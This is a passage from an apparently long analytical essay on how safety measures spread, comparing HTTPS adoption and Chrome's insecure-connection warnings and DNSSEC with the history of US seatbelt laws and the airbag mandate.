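The effect of the search ranking is the hardest to isolate. Google applied the rule to every site at once, which left no unaffected sites for comparison. It also did so a year after the Snowden disclosures and shortly before HTTP/2, so the effects of all three are hard to separate. Any effect of the ranking may also have come from site owners who overestimated a signal that Google described as slight.

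Local conditions mattered too. In February 2017, Chrome users on Windows loaded 63% of their pages over HTTPS in the United States, 36% in Japan and 29% in South Korea. Browsers and certificate prices were similar in all three countries, and Felt and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### The federal directive of 2015

The White House's June 2015 order applied only to federal agencies and gave them until the end of 2016 to move their public websites to HTTPS. *Tracking the US government's progress on moving HTTPS* (2017), a review by 18F, a technology office within the government, found that the share of executive branch .gov domains using HTTPS had grown from a clear minority to a clear majority, and that the government had overtaken the private sector in adopting it.

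The order worked on the sites it covered, but these were roughly a thousand .gov domains and their subdomains, at a time when the world had more than 300 million registered domain names. Private sites were adopting HTTPS quickly in the same months for other reasons, and there is little sign that the order led many of them to switch.

### The sites that are left

HTTPS's share of page loads stopped growing around 2020, at 95–99%. Much of the remainder was traffic to private addresses, such as a home router's setup page. An outside issuer cannot easily provide certificates for these because the same address exists on many networks. Excluding them, HTTPS covered about 97% of page loads on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac.

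Most of the remaining public HTTP sites were not hard to convert. Thompson and colleagues found that for many of the organisations responsible, the move "simply has not received attention". Many of their addresses only forwarded visitors to an encrypted page. This happened too quickly for Chrome to show its warning label, so the owners felt no pressure to change.

This is why Google chose the permission prompt it announced in October 2025. It turned the prompt on for more than a billion users of Chrome's stricter security mode in spring 2026, and for everyone else in October 2026, as planned. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that the old label appeared only after the browser had made the unsafe connection, while the new prompt appears before it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission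 prompt* that, in early results, nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more. Chrome remembers a user's approval unless two weeks pass without a visit, and it exempts private addresses. Google says no other browser has yet made such a prompt the default for all its users.

### Why DNSSEC had no such push

DNSSEC, the signing system for domain-name records, began with advantages that HTTPS lacked. The US government ordered its agencies to adopt it in 2008, seven years before it ordered them to adopt HTTPS, and the top level of the domain-name system has been signed since 2010. Yet by the mid-2020s only about one in twenty .com names were signed, and roughly a third of internet users relied on lookup services that checked the signatures.

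HTTPS needs support from both browsers and websites, and browsers had it from the beginning. With DNSSEC, domain owners gain little from signing their records until lookup software checks the signatures, and checking achieves little until owners sign. The same problem stopped DANE, a 2012 proposal to use signed domain records to authenticate a site's encryption key. Aas and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it had "essentially no server deployment" and that no major browser supported it. Provenance metadata similarly needs adoption on both sides.

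Browser makers were also poorly placed to break the deadlock. A browser usually leaves the lookup to the operating system and a server run by the internet provider, so it often cannot tell whether a record was signed. A browser that refused unsigned names would have cut its users off from most of the web, and they could have switched to a rival. The security gain was also small, because HTTPS already catches many forgeries. An attacker who sends a visitor to the wrong server normally has no valid certificate for the real name.

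An attacker who can forge domain records may get around that protection by deceiving the issuer during its check and obtaining a real certificate, a weakness that Aas and colleagues acknowledge in Let's Encrypt. The victims would be the site's visitors, so DNSSEC too has an external benefit, but no browser label shows it to them. Uptake rose where someone had the leverage to encourage it. The organisations that run the Dutch and Swedish national domains gave discounts to the companies that sell names if those names were signed, and around half or more of the names there are now signed.

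### Was it a private mandate?

Google decided on its own to warn people away from unencrypted sites, and site owners could not appeal. The software developer and blogger Dave Winer objected in 2018 that the web did not belong to Google and that the warnings would scare readers away from old sites that nobody maintained. Other owners of small sites complained about the extra work for pages with nothing secret on them.

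Even a site with nothing secret on it, such as one about garden birds, puts visitors at risk if it is unencrypted, because an attacker on the network can replace its pages with malicious ones. Site owners still had a fair complaint about the burden, since they do the work and strangers get most of the benefit. Some also faced a fee. In April 2018, three months before Chrome began to show a warning on every unencrypted page, one GoDaddy plan charged $75 for a certificate. Customers on that plan could pay, move to another host, or accept the warning, but an abandoned archive had no one to make that choice.

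The pressure to use HTTPS also gave power to the companies that issue certificates. To comply with US sanctions law, Let's Encrypt refuses certificates to people on the Treasury's sanctions list and limits its service to some governments, though it is one of the few issuers that will serve names under Iran's national domain. Losing a certificate was an inconvenience for most sites when encryption was optional, but a site can now lose most of its visitors without one. Aas and colleagues argue that issuers should therefore not police content, and Let's Encrypt stopped checking applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites.

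Google also had commercial reasons to act. Encryption stops internet providers from inserting advertisements into pages and makes it harder for them to build profiles of their customers, and both practices compete with Google's business. Google's commercial interest doesn't make the warnings wrong, but gatekeepers may push hardest for the protections that benefit them, so site owners elsewhere cannot count on a similar push.

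The main restraint on Google was the risk of annoying its own users. It first tested the new warning on a small share of them, and users can still click past it or turn it off. This restraint protects site owners only while few users see warnings.

The speed of the latest change shows how much power browser makers still have. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificates that depend on an issuer's key of a common type called P-256. If a site's owner has not replaced an affected certificate by then, visitors will see a full-page warning before they reach the site. Owners have just over three months' notice, compared with the eighteen months the White House gave federal agencies.

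## Why seatbelts needed two laws

Governments needed one law to get seatbelts into cars and a second to get people to wear them. Seatbelts lacked the advantages that let HTTPS spread without a general law. No firm controlled access to the road as browser makers control access to the web, and every occupant had to buckle up on every trip.

### Ford's attempt to sell safety

American carmakers first offered seatbelts as a product. *Seat Belts: 1949-1956* (Ronan, 1979), a history for the US Department of Transportation, reports that the carmaker Nash put them in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that owners had used only 1,000.

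In September 1955 Ford launched its 1956 models with a safety package. Stronger door latches and a steering wheel that gave way slowly in a crash were standard, while lap belts and dashboard padding cost extra. Ford set aside a third of its advertising budget to promote safety, but by the following spring it was advertising style and horsepower again. According to The Henry Ford museum's note on one of the advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, promoting safety did not increase sales, and many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell."

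Ronan disputes that conclusion. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6%, and Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6% to 28.4%. Ford reported that one in seven buyers ordered belts, though Ronan also cites a count of 11.2%, or about one in nine. Demand surprised the company, which needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month. Ronan also repeats Ralph Nader's account that General Motors executives pressed Ford to stop because talk of crashes might discourage people from buying cars.

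The sales figures make it unlikely that the campaign caused Ford's bad year, but they don't show that belts would have become universal without a law. Ford's buyers had seen more safety advertising than any buyers before them, yet at least six in seven declined to pay about $30 to have a pair of belts installed. Ronan estimates that no more than 5% to 7% of buyers across the industry ordered them.

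Buyers also had trouble telling a good belt from a bad one. In 1956 Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, tested 39 brands, and two-thirds failed. A common standard would have helped, but the carmakers' trade association, which General Motors dominated, had opposed a project to write one.

### The laws on installation

Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, in 1959. A single strap crossed the lap and chest and fastened with one buckle, and Volvo let other carmakers use the patent. Waters, Macnabb and Brown (1998), in *A Half Century of Attempts to Re-Solve Vehicle Occupant Safety*, report that imported European cars offered an early self-adjusting version in the 1960s. American makers instead fitted separate lap and shoulder belts with two buckles and no automatic adjustment, so a driver wearing both often could not reach the dashboard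 controls. Poor design was therefore part of what put Americans off belts.

State laws came before the federal one. According to *Occupant Restraints and Traffic Crash Loss Reduction* (Ruschmann, Treat and Joscelyn, 1981), Wisconsin became the first state to require anchorages, the mounting points for belts, in new cars in 1962. Other states followed, and by 1966 American carmakers were voluntarily putting lap belts in all their cars because they expected a mandate.

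In 1966, a year after Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the car industry's record, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set safety standards for cars. The first standards took effect in 1968 and required seatbelts. Carmakers had warned that the rules would raise prices and reduce sales. They put the cost of the new belts at $23 to $34 a car, while two senators estimated about $3. Waters and colleagues found no resulting fall in sales.

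### Why people left their belts unfastened

By the late 1970s nearly every American car had belts, but few people wore them. Ruschmann and colleagues cite NHTSA surveys that found 13% of drivers belted in 1978 and 11% in 1979. By contrast, in a National Safety Council survey in the 1960s, 44% of drivers who had chosen belts as an option said they always wore them. People tend to overstate such habits, but part of the gap probably arose because the installation law gave belts to millions of people who had never wanted them.

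Publicity did little to raise seatbelt use. In 1968 the National Safety Council received $51.5 million worth of free media time to promote belts, and it ran similar campaigns in 1972 and 1973. *Alternatives to Mandatory Passive Restraint Systems*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1982 background paper, reports that interviews showed no change in use. Campaigns in Canada, Britain and France either had no effect or raised use slightly and briefly.

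Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein offered a psychological explanation in their 1978 paper *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*. Each safe trip rewards drivers for skipping the belt, while those who fasten it get nothing for the effort. People also tend to ignore risks that seem close to zero. In an earlier experiment by the same group, players of a farm-management game could insure against several hazards with the same average loss. Only 33% insured against a ruinous loss with a probability of 0.002, but 73% insured against a much smaller loss with a probability of 0.25.

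From a federal survey that counted 163 billion car and truck trips a year, Slovic and colleagues estimated that about one trip in 3.5 million kills the traveller. About one in 100,000 causes an injury that is still disabling after the day of the crash. At 800 trips a year, a person makes 40,000 trips in 50 years. If each trip is independent, the lifetime risks are:

Death: 1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)^40,000 ≈ 0.011

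Disabling injury: 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^40,000 ≈ 0.33

The arithmetic is correct, though the inputs are rough. One death per 3.5 million trips implies about 46,700 deaths a year, which is plausible when about 50,000 people a year, including pedestrians, were dying on American roads. Slovic and colleagues assumed about 40 injuries for every death, which works out at one injury per 87,500 trips and raises the lifetime risk of injury from 33% to 37%. Other estimates differ more. Ruschmann and colleagues put the lifetime risk of death at one in 50, and *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* (Allman, 1985), a magazine article on Slovic's later work, gives one in 140. In all these estimates, the risk is negligible on any one trip but substantial over a lifetime.

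Slovic and colleagues concluded that there was "an element of rationality" in not wearing a seatbelt. The time it takes to buckle up does not support this. Ronan puts it at about two seconds, and a belt cuts the risk of death by about 45%, so buckling up prevents one death in roughly 7.8 million trips. That is about 15.6 million seconds, or 180 days, of people's time per death prevented, which is well worth it. The ratio of time spent to deaths prevented is the same for one trip as for 40,000. Herley did a similar calculation for phishing and found that checking web addresses was not worth the time, because the expected loss was so small. A better defence of not wearing a belt is the discomfort of wearing one throughout a trip, which the Office of Technology Assessment pointed to and this calculation leaves out.

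Slovic and colleagues hoped that people would buckle up if they thought about the risk over a lifetime of driving. They tested this on 79 people, mostly students, recruited through a university newspaper advertisement. One group read the risk per trip and a statement that belts were unnecessary. The other read the lifetime risk and a statement that belts were important. Only 4 of the 41 people in the first group expected to change their habits, while 39% of the second group expected to wear belts more. Because the groups read different advice as well as different numbers, the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also measured only intentions.

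Slovic and Norman Schwalm later made advertisements about lifetime risk and tested their effect on behaviour with several hundred volunteers. Some found the approach persuasive, but Allman reports that observers in the parking lot saw no increase in belt use as the volunteers drove away. Slovic called the effort "one more flop to an impressive list of failures." By January 1985 he was arguing for seatbelt laws in the Wall Street Journal, under the title *Only new laws will spur seat-belt use*.

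### The ignition interlock

Before any American state passed a law requiring people to wear seatbelts, federal regulators tried to enforce belt use through the design of cars. Cars from the early 1970s buzzed if a belt was undone. New cars of the 1974 model year had an ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts.

The interlocks had technical faults, and the public was furious. In October 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring them or any warning sound longer than eight seconds. Canada had never required the interlock, and Waters and colleagues report that most carmakers left it off cars bound for Canada or added a bypass switch.

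Google extended Chrome's "Not secure" label in stages, but the interlock affected every buyer of a new car at once, when most drivers did not wear belts. Those drivers could also vote members of Congress out of office, while the owners of small websites had no similar power over Google.

### The laws on wearing belts

In 1970 the Australian state of Victoria became the first place to make wearing a seatbelt compulsory. Use reached 70% to 80%, and according to the Office of Technology Assessment's chapter, the law cut death rates by 20% in urban crashes and 10% in rural ones. By 1984 more than thirty countries had such laws. In Britain, years of publicity had achieved little. After its law took effect in January 1983, use in the front seats rose from about 40% to more than 90%.

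American states moved later, partly because most people opposed compulsory belts, including more than three-quarters of respondents in a late-1970s poll. The Canadian province of British Columbia had public medical and vehicle insurance, so voters there could see that they paid for other people's injuries. Waters and colleagues cite a claim by the province's doctors in 1976 that belts would have saved 115 of the previous year's 717 crash victims, and that each of those victims cost the province $150,000. About 65% of residents supported the province's belt law when it passed in 1977, but in New York many people argued that unbelted drivers endangered only themselves.

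New York passed its law requiring people to wear seatbelts in 1984, to take effect the following January, and most other states followed within a few years. Carmakers campaigned for these laws because, under a 1984 federal rule, they would not have to install airbags or automatic belts if enough states passed such laws.

| Place | Before the law | Soon after | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
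| British Columbia, cities (law of 1977) | 28% | 73% | 55% in 1980, near 90% by the late 1990s | Waters and colleagues |
| New York (law in force from 1985) | Not reported | Over 70% | 40% after three months | Waters and colleagues |

Seatbelt use jumped in both British Columbia and New York, then fell back. These declines fit the simple model's prediction that belt use lasts only as long as the pressure does. British Columbia reversed its decline by combining police checks with publicity about the checks. According to Waters and colleagues, New York's police probably took the law less seriously.

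National use rose more slowly. It went from below 15% before the state laws to above 80% in 2006, according to the National Academies' *The Impact of Legislation, Enforcement, and Sanctions on Safety Belt Use* (2007). *The National Occupant Protection Use Survey*, by Polson, Werth and Enriquez, reports that the first national survey to observe drivers on the road found 58% use in 1994, when 47 states had some kind of belt law. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) gives the latest figure, 91.3% of people in the front seats.

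A primary seatbelt law lets police stop a car because someone inside is unbelted, while a secondary law lets them enforce the belt rule only after stopping the car for another offence, such as an expired licence plate. By May 2025, 35 states and the District of Columbia had primary laws, and 14 states had secondary ones. In 2003, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav estimated from state records for 1983 to 1997 that a secondary law raised seatbelt use by about 11 percentage points and a primary law by about 22.

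The gap is now much smaller. In 2025 NHTSA found 91.9% of front-seat occupants belted in states with primary laws and 88.7% in other states, and the margins of error overlap. Drivers in states that chose stricter laws may already have been more willing to buckle up, so even this difference may not be entirely due to enforcement.

New Hampshire is the only state where adults may legally ride unbelted. State surveys in the late 2010s found that about two-thirds to three-quarters of front-seat occupants there wore belts, well below the national rate but several times the American rate before 1984. People in New Hampshire drive cars with seatbelt chimes, visit states with belt laws, and grew up after belts had become normal. So a mandate can create a habit that no longer depends entirely on the penalty, which the simple model does not capture.

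### Do belts make people drive worse?

Some economists doubt that more belts mean proportionally fewer deaths, because protected drivers may take more risks. In the 1975 study behind this idea, Peltzman used data from before federal regulation to predict how many people would have died without it, then compared this with actual deaths through 1972. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the required devices, but Peltzman found virtually no net reduction. Over time, fewer people seemed to die inside cars while more pedestrians died, but he did not find the same pattern when he compared states. Belts are a weak explanation for this result, because most drivers in those years didn't wear them and so had little reason to feel protected by them.

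Belt laws gave economists a better test, since states introduced them in different years and belt use rose sharply each time. Cohen and Einav used these increases to study how belt use affected deaths. If wearing belts made drivers more reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died. Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence of this, and overall deaths fell, though by much less than NHTSA's estimates implied. *Seat Belt Usage and Compensating Behavior*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, presented the study as evidence against the theory that people adjust their driving to keep their risk constant.

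Research on other devices has given mixed results. In 2006 Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering studied drivers in Washington State and found that safety-conscious people were more likely to buy cars with airbags and antilock brakes. But the devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggested that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2024) found that driver-assistance systems such as automatic braking reduced crashes by more than half, even allowing for any change in how people drove. The study compared versions of the same car model that gained the systems in different years, using all police-reported crashes in Texas from 2010 to 2018. Offsetting behaviour therefore seems to depend on the device, and it need not cancel the benefit.

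Researchers now disagree about how to measure the effect of seatbelts. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) object to two common methods. Crash tests don't account for how people drive, and police reports include only people who crashed. Studies that use these methods find that belts cut deaths by 40% to 60%. Studies that compare whole states before and after belt laws find a reduction of about 10%, and a 2024 study that added 22 years of data to Cohen and Einav's work produced estimates similar to theirs. Maheshri and Winston consider the state studies more reliable because they also count drivers who never crashed.

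People who wear seatbelts differ from those who don't in other ways that affect their risk of death. In 2024, unbelted people made up 8.8% of front-seat occupants in NHTSA's daytime survey but 39.7% of daytime front-seat deaths, so their death rate was nearly seven times that of belted people. A belt that cuts the risk of death by 45% to 60% would explain a ratio of only about two. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from speeding, drinking and other habits that go with not wearing a belt. The last people to buckle up are therefore among the most dangerous drivers, and a law that persuades mainly careful people will save fewer lives than its effect on belt use suggests.

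But the two sets of estimates measure different things, as Maheshri and Winston acknowledge. If a belt cuts its wearer's risk of death by 45% and a law raises use from 15% to 35%, total deaths fall by only 9.7% even if nobody drives differently, because most people's belt use has not changed. A fall of about 10% after a law is therefore consistent with belts working as well as the crash studies find.

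Maheshri and Winston also point out that belt use rose from about 70% to 92% between 2000 and 2023 while road deaths fell by only 2%. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of belts, because the death total includes pedestrians, whose deaths rose by about half over the same period, and because drivers also drove more miles and acquired smartphones.

Maheshri and Winston also object that states acted too early. Nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed compulsory belts in a 1984 poll, and in 1995 about a third of motorists were still breaking the new laws. Maheshri and Winston take this as a sign that for many people the bother outweighed the benefit. But they also accept that few motorists now seem worse off overall for wearing a belt. Either many people had misjudged the bother, or it shrank once buckling up became a habit, so opinion before the laws poorly predicted how people would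 feel about belts after a few years of wearing them.

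## How airbags went from failed option to legal requirement

Airbags protect people automatically, while seatbelt laws had to change what millions of people did on every trip. American regulators were trying to require airbags well before any state had a seatbelt law, but it took them more than twenty years to succeed. When Congress made airbags compulsory in 1991, carmakers were already putting them in more than a third of new cars.

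### Protection without effort

When sensors trigger an airbag, a propellant ignites and gives off nitrogen, which a screen cools before it enters the bag. According to Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags*, a driver's bag fills to 2.3 cubic feet in 30 milliseconds. The driver then moves into it and pushes the gas out through vents over another 45 milliseconds, which absorbs energy and softens the driver's impact with the inside of the car. A passenger's bag is about twice as big and takes slightly longer to fill. Because the bag has to be in place before the person reaches it, it bursts out with enough force to endanger anyone sitting too close.

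Regulators called this kind of protection a passive restraint. The injury researcher William Haddon began work on a standard for it as the first head of the federal road-safety agency. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Alternatives to Mandatory Passive Restraint Systems* explains why the other options looked weak. By the most optimistic estimate, an all-out publicity campaign would raise belt use to no more than 40%. Insurers could have paid people to wear belts, but they had no easy way to check who wore them.

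The airbag's main rival was the automatic belt, which wraps around the occupant without being buckled. It was much cheaper, but owners could disconnect many versions. A survey of Volkswagen Rabbit owners with automatic belts found that 22% had disconnected them.

### Rules made and cancelled, 1970 to 1981

The agency's first proposals, around 1970, would have required passive protection in every seat and every type of crash. This account comes from *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history that IIHS supported. Albaum was an insurance executive and IIHS board member, and does not claim to be neutral. Ford and General Motors had both helped to develop airbags, probably to gain an edge over competitors, but they came to oppose a requirement. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld the agency's power to require technology that was still in development. The deadlines were delayed anyway, and 1974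 cars had the ignition interlock, which Ford had proposed in 1970 as an alternative to airbags.

GM sold airbags as an option on some large Cadillacs, Buicks and Oldsmobiles from 1974 to 1976. It had planned more than a million cars with airbags, then cut the plan to 150,000, and sold a little over 10,000. *Automaker Response to Passive Restraint Regulation* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004), a study for California's air-pollution regulator, reports that dealers partly blamed the price of $225 to $315. GM told Congress that it had charged far less than the airbags cost, given dealers a ten-minute film to show customers, and bought full-page newspaper advertisements. But a 1976 Wall Street Journal survey found that many dealers knew little about airbags, seldom mentioned them, and often talked interested buyers out of them. Some people who wanted a car with airbags could not find one. GM's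 low sales are therefore weak evidence of what well-informed buyers would have done.

In 1976 the transportation secretary, William Coleman, chose a trial instead of a requirement. Waters and colleagues report that carmakers agreed to build 250,000 airbag cars a year, which the government would monitor. In 1977 Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, ordered carmakers to put airbags or automatic belts in all large cars by the 1982 model year and in small ones by 1984. His order released the companies from the trial under a clause they had negotiated, and the trial never took place.

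The Reagan administration, which wanted to help a struggling car industry, cancelled Adams's rule in October 1981, before it had taken effect. In 1977 NHTSA had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 they planned to use automatic belts in about 99%, nearly all of them easy to detach. NHTSA reasoned that people would detach the belts, so the rule might cost about $1 billion a year and save few lives.

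### The State Farm ruling

State Farm and other insurers sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court in 1983. The justices accepted that a new administration may change policy, but held that an agency repealing a rule must examine the evidence and explain how it supports the decision, just as it must when adopting one.

All nine justices found that NHTSA had failed this test with airbags. If detachable belts were useless, the obvious remedy was to stop accepting them and require airbags. NHTSA itself considered airbags effective but had not discussed this option. The Court wrote that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost", and that the agency could not treat the industry's choice of a poor design as a reason to give up.

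By five votes to four, the Court also found that NHTSA had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. An ordinary belt protects only people who fasten it on each trip, while an automatic belt keeps working until someone unhooks it. The Court thought this difference would probably turn many occasional users into regular ones. NHTSA had also failed to explain why it did not require non-detachable belts.

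After the ruling, the government needed a much better argument to drop the rule, though airbags were still not compulsory. Meanwhile, the administration that had cancelled the requirement had also kept some airbag suppliers in business. NHTSA's administrator, Raymond Peck, had pressed carmakers to continue their work on airbags and used federal contracts to support the small industry. The government bought more than 5,000 Ford Tempos with airbags.

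### The compromise of 1984

In July 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the new transportation secretary, issued a rule that again let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts. She said she did not require airbags alone because they were unlikely to be as cost-effective as automatic belts. Arnould and Grabowski had reached the same conclusion in 1981. She also said that the public knew little about airbags and might turn against them, and that some critics doubted the department could lawfully require a single design. The rule applied to 10% of cars built after 1 September 1986, 25% a year later, 40% the year after, and all cars from September 1989. To encourage airbags, it counted a car that protected its driver with something other than an automatic belt as one and a half cars towards these targets.

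The rule would lapse if, by 1 April 1989, states with two-thirds of the US population had passed seatbelt laws that met Dole's conditions. Critics called this clause the "trapdoor". Carmakers set up a group, Traffic Safety Now, to campaign for such laws. Insurers and safety groups wanted both belt laws and airbags, so they tried to make sure that each law broke at least one condition. For example, Dole required a fine of at least $25, but New Jersey set a maximum of $20. California's law would have been repealed automatically if the department had counted it towards the two-thirds.

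The 1984 federal rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts would have been cancelled if states with two-thirds of the US population had passed qualifying seat belt laws. That didn't happen, so the rule covered every 1990 model car. Many of the state belt laws passed during the fight over the rule were deliberately weak, and few let police stop a car for a belt offence alone.

A second compromise mattered more for airbags. In 1986 Ford asked NHTSA to accept cars with a driver's airbag and an ordinary passenger belt beyond the phase-in period. Ford said that it had not solved the problems with passenger airbags, including the danger to children sitting out of position, and that airbags would disappear without more time. IIHS supported Ford, while Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, and other consumer advocates thought Ford was exaggerating the difficulties. In March 1987 NHTSA agreed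 to accept such cars until September 1993.

### Carmakers begin to advertise airbags

Mercedes-Benz began selling a driver's airbag in the United States in 1984 for $800 to $900 and made it standard on all its models within about three years. Its advertisements showed crash tests in slow motion. Ford had less success offering the same device on cheaper cars, the Tempo and Mercury Topaz. It charged $815 for the option and by May 1987 had sold only 1,453 cars with it, even though its chief executive had taken charge of the sales effort. Ford then temporarily cut the price to $295.

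In May 1988 Chrysler became the first American company to commit to making airbags standard equipment. Its chairman, Lee Iacocca, had fought them as president of Ford in the 1970s, and Chrysler joked about his change of mind in its advertisements. Ford followed a month later with the 1989 Lincoln Continental, which had airbags for the driver and the front passenger.

News coverage also helped. In March 1990 two Chrysler LeBarons collided head-on in Culpeper, Virginia, and both drivers walked away, although only one was wearing a belt. Chrysler based a television campaign on the crash, and other advertisements showed Iacocca talking to survivors.

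This table shows how fast airbags spread in new cars. The percentages are approximate and come from dividing the sales counts in Abeles and colleagues by total car sales. Some cars had a driver's airbag and an automatic belt for the passenger.

| Model year | Driver's airbag | Passenger's airbag | Automatic belts | Federal requirement for cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1% | 0% | 15% | Airbags or automatic belts in 10% |
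| 1988 | 2% | 0% | 29% | The same, in 25% |
| 1989 | 6% | 0% | 40% | The same, in 40% |
| 1990 | 25% | Under 1% | 65% | The same, in all cars |
| 1991 | 37% | 1% | 62% | No change |
| 1992 | 49% | 5% | 46% | No change |
| 1993 | 59% | 15% | 29% | No change |
| 1994 | 81% | 56% | 11% | Driver-only airbags no longer enough |
| 1995 | 93% | 83% | 0% | No change |
| 1996 | 97% | 91% | 0% | No change |
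| 1997 | 99% | 99% | 0% | Both airbags in 95% |

President George H. W. Bush signed the airbag requirement into law on 18 December 1991 as part of a large transport bill. The law required airbags for the driver and front passenger in 95% of each maker's cars built from September 1996, in all cars a year later, and in all light trucks, including vans, pickups and SUVs, from September 1998. About half of new cars already had a driver's airbag when Bush signed the law, and nearly all did by the last model year before its first deadline.

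### Buyers or the rule?

Mannering and Winston, who credit buyers for the spread of airbags, estimated that the average buyer would have paid $331 for a driver's airbag in 1991 and $512 in 1994. Engineers working for NHTSA took apart airbag systems from four mass-produced 1992 models and estimated that a driver's airbag added $226 to $308 to the retail price. By these figures, airbags could have spread through most of the market without a law.

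The decline of automatic belts also supports this view. They satisfied the 1984 rule at a lower cost than airbags, and in 1990 most new cars had them. By 1995 they were gone, although no rule yet prohibited them. Japanese makers, for example, switched quickly to airbags. Only 6% of their 1990 models sold in the United States had airbags, compared with a third of American makers' cars. By 1992 the Japanese figure was 54%, slightly above the American one.

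But the 1984 rule influenced the estimates of what buyers would pay. From the 1990 model year, new-car buyers had to choose between an airbag and an automatic belt for the driver, because ordinary belts alone were no longer an option. Many people disliked automatic belts, so some of the $512 may reflect what buyers would pay to avoid them.

The rule may also have made airbags affordable. Another NHTSA study estimated that the Tempo's airbag would add $815 to the retail price if Ford made 25,000 a year, but only $258 if it made 350,000. Low sales kept the price high, which in turn discouraged sales. This is a critical-mass problem like the one in the simple model of adoption, except that it works through cost. Federal purchases, the extra credit for airbags and the 1990 deadline gave companies a reason to make more airbags. Albaum argues that Mannering and Winston overlook this period, and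 that without government support airbags would probably have disappeared in the early 1980s.

The timing suggests that the rule also affected when carmakers installed airbags. The share of cars with a driver's airbag rose from 6% to 25% in the 1990 model year, just as the requirement for automatic protection expanded to all cars. The share with a passenger airbag rose from 15% to 56% in the 1994 model year, the first in which a driver's airbag alone was no longer enough. Buyer demand alone is unlikely to explain increases that match two federal deadlines. Buyers did influence how carmakers met those deadlines, since the 1990 rule allowed automatic belts as an alternative to airbags throughout.

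Lawsuits and insurers probably mattered less to the final surge. Roger Maugh, Ford's safety director, said the company would keep facing trouble in court unless the people in its cars were restrained. But most suits over missing airbags came after 1990, when Chrysler and Ford had already committed to airbags, and the Supreme Court ended them in 2000. Earlier, the fear of suits over airbags that failed or went off by accident had given carmakers a reason not to install them.

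Insurers also offered financial incentives. Allstate's 30% discount in the 1970s did little for GM's airbag sales. In 1988 USAA, a Texas insurer, began paying customers $300 for choosing an airbag, but Abeles and colleagues found no good measure of the effect of such incentives. The insurers' lawsuit probably did more than their incentives, since it preserved the rule.

Europe is a better test of what buyers would do without a mandate, because its governments did not require airbags. Carmakers there had offered them for some time, mostly in expensive cars, but the public showed little interest until around 1990 and 1991, when magazines began reporting that airbags saved even people who wore belts. By 1995 observers expected 40% to 50% of new European cars to have a driver's airbag, compared with 93% in the United States. Demand therefore made airbags common without a law, though more slowly.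 But American rules had helped to develop the airbags Europeans were buying, and the crashes they read about were American.

American light trucks are another comparison, because the 1984 rule did not cover them. In the 1995 model year, federal rules required automatic protection in only 20% of each maker's light trucks, but 85% of new ones had a driver's airbag. Carmakers may have been preparing for the stricter deadlines ahead, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of demand either.

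The available evidence suggests that the federal rule and government purchases kept airbags from being abandoned and brought the first large production runs, and that buyers then chose airbags over a cheaper device the law also allowed. The 1991 statute mostly confirmed that choice and extended airbags to the last few models. Records of when carmakers committed money to airbag designs, and what sales they expected if the rule were rescinded, would help test this account, as would sales of otherwise identical cars offered with and without airbags, with the airbags priced as mass-produced parts.

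### Deaths caused by airbags

Federal tests required airbags to protect an unbelted man of average size in a 30 mph crash into a barrier. An airbag powerful enough for this could kill a child or a short driver who was too close when it opened, even in a minor crash. GM had warned of the danger to small children in 1979. But Waters and colleagues point out that carmakers had "cried wolf" over the dangers of seatbelts, so regulators were less inclined to believe them about airbags.

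By June 1998 NHTSA had attributed 105 deaths to airbags. The dead were 40 drivers, 30 of them women, and 65 passengers, all but four of them infants or children. Most of the children had been riding unrestrained, and most of the infants had been in rear-facing seats, which put the baby's head close to the airbag. A 1996 IIHS study estimated that passenger airbags cut deaths among front passengers by 11% overall, but among children under ten, deaths in frontal crashes were 33% higher than expected.

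Both the end of the driver-only option in 1993 and consumer demand pushed carmakers to install passenger airbags before they had solved the danger to children. In a 1992 survey, 54% of people planning to buy a new car called passenger airbags very important. Albaum found that no manufacturer used the danger to children as a reason to hold the airbags back.

European makers often used driver's airbags that were 30% to 50% smaller than American ones, because most drivers in northern Europe wore belts. Studies of small numbers of European crashes found none of the serious injuries seen in the United States. American airbags were dangerous partly because regulators had written the requirement to protect people who would not buckle up.

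NHTSA first responded with stronger warning labels and advice to put children in the back seat. In March 1997 it allowed carmakers to make airbags 20% to 35% less powerful, and most did so for the 1998 model year. Some consumer groups objected that more unbelted adults would die with weaker airbags. Ricardo Martinez, NHTSA's head at the time, later said the agency had been willing to lose young adults' lives to save children. Later studies found no significant increase in deaths overall, so the trade-off was smaller than expected.

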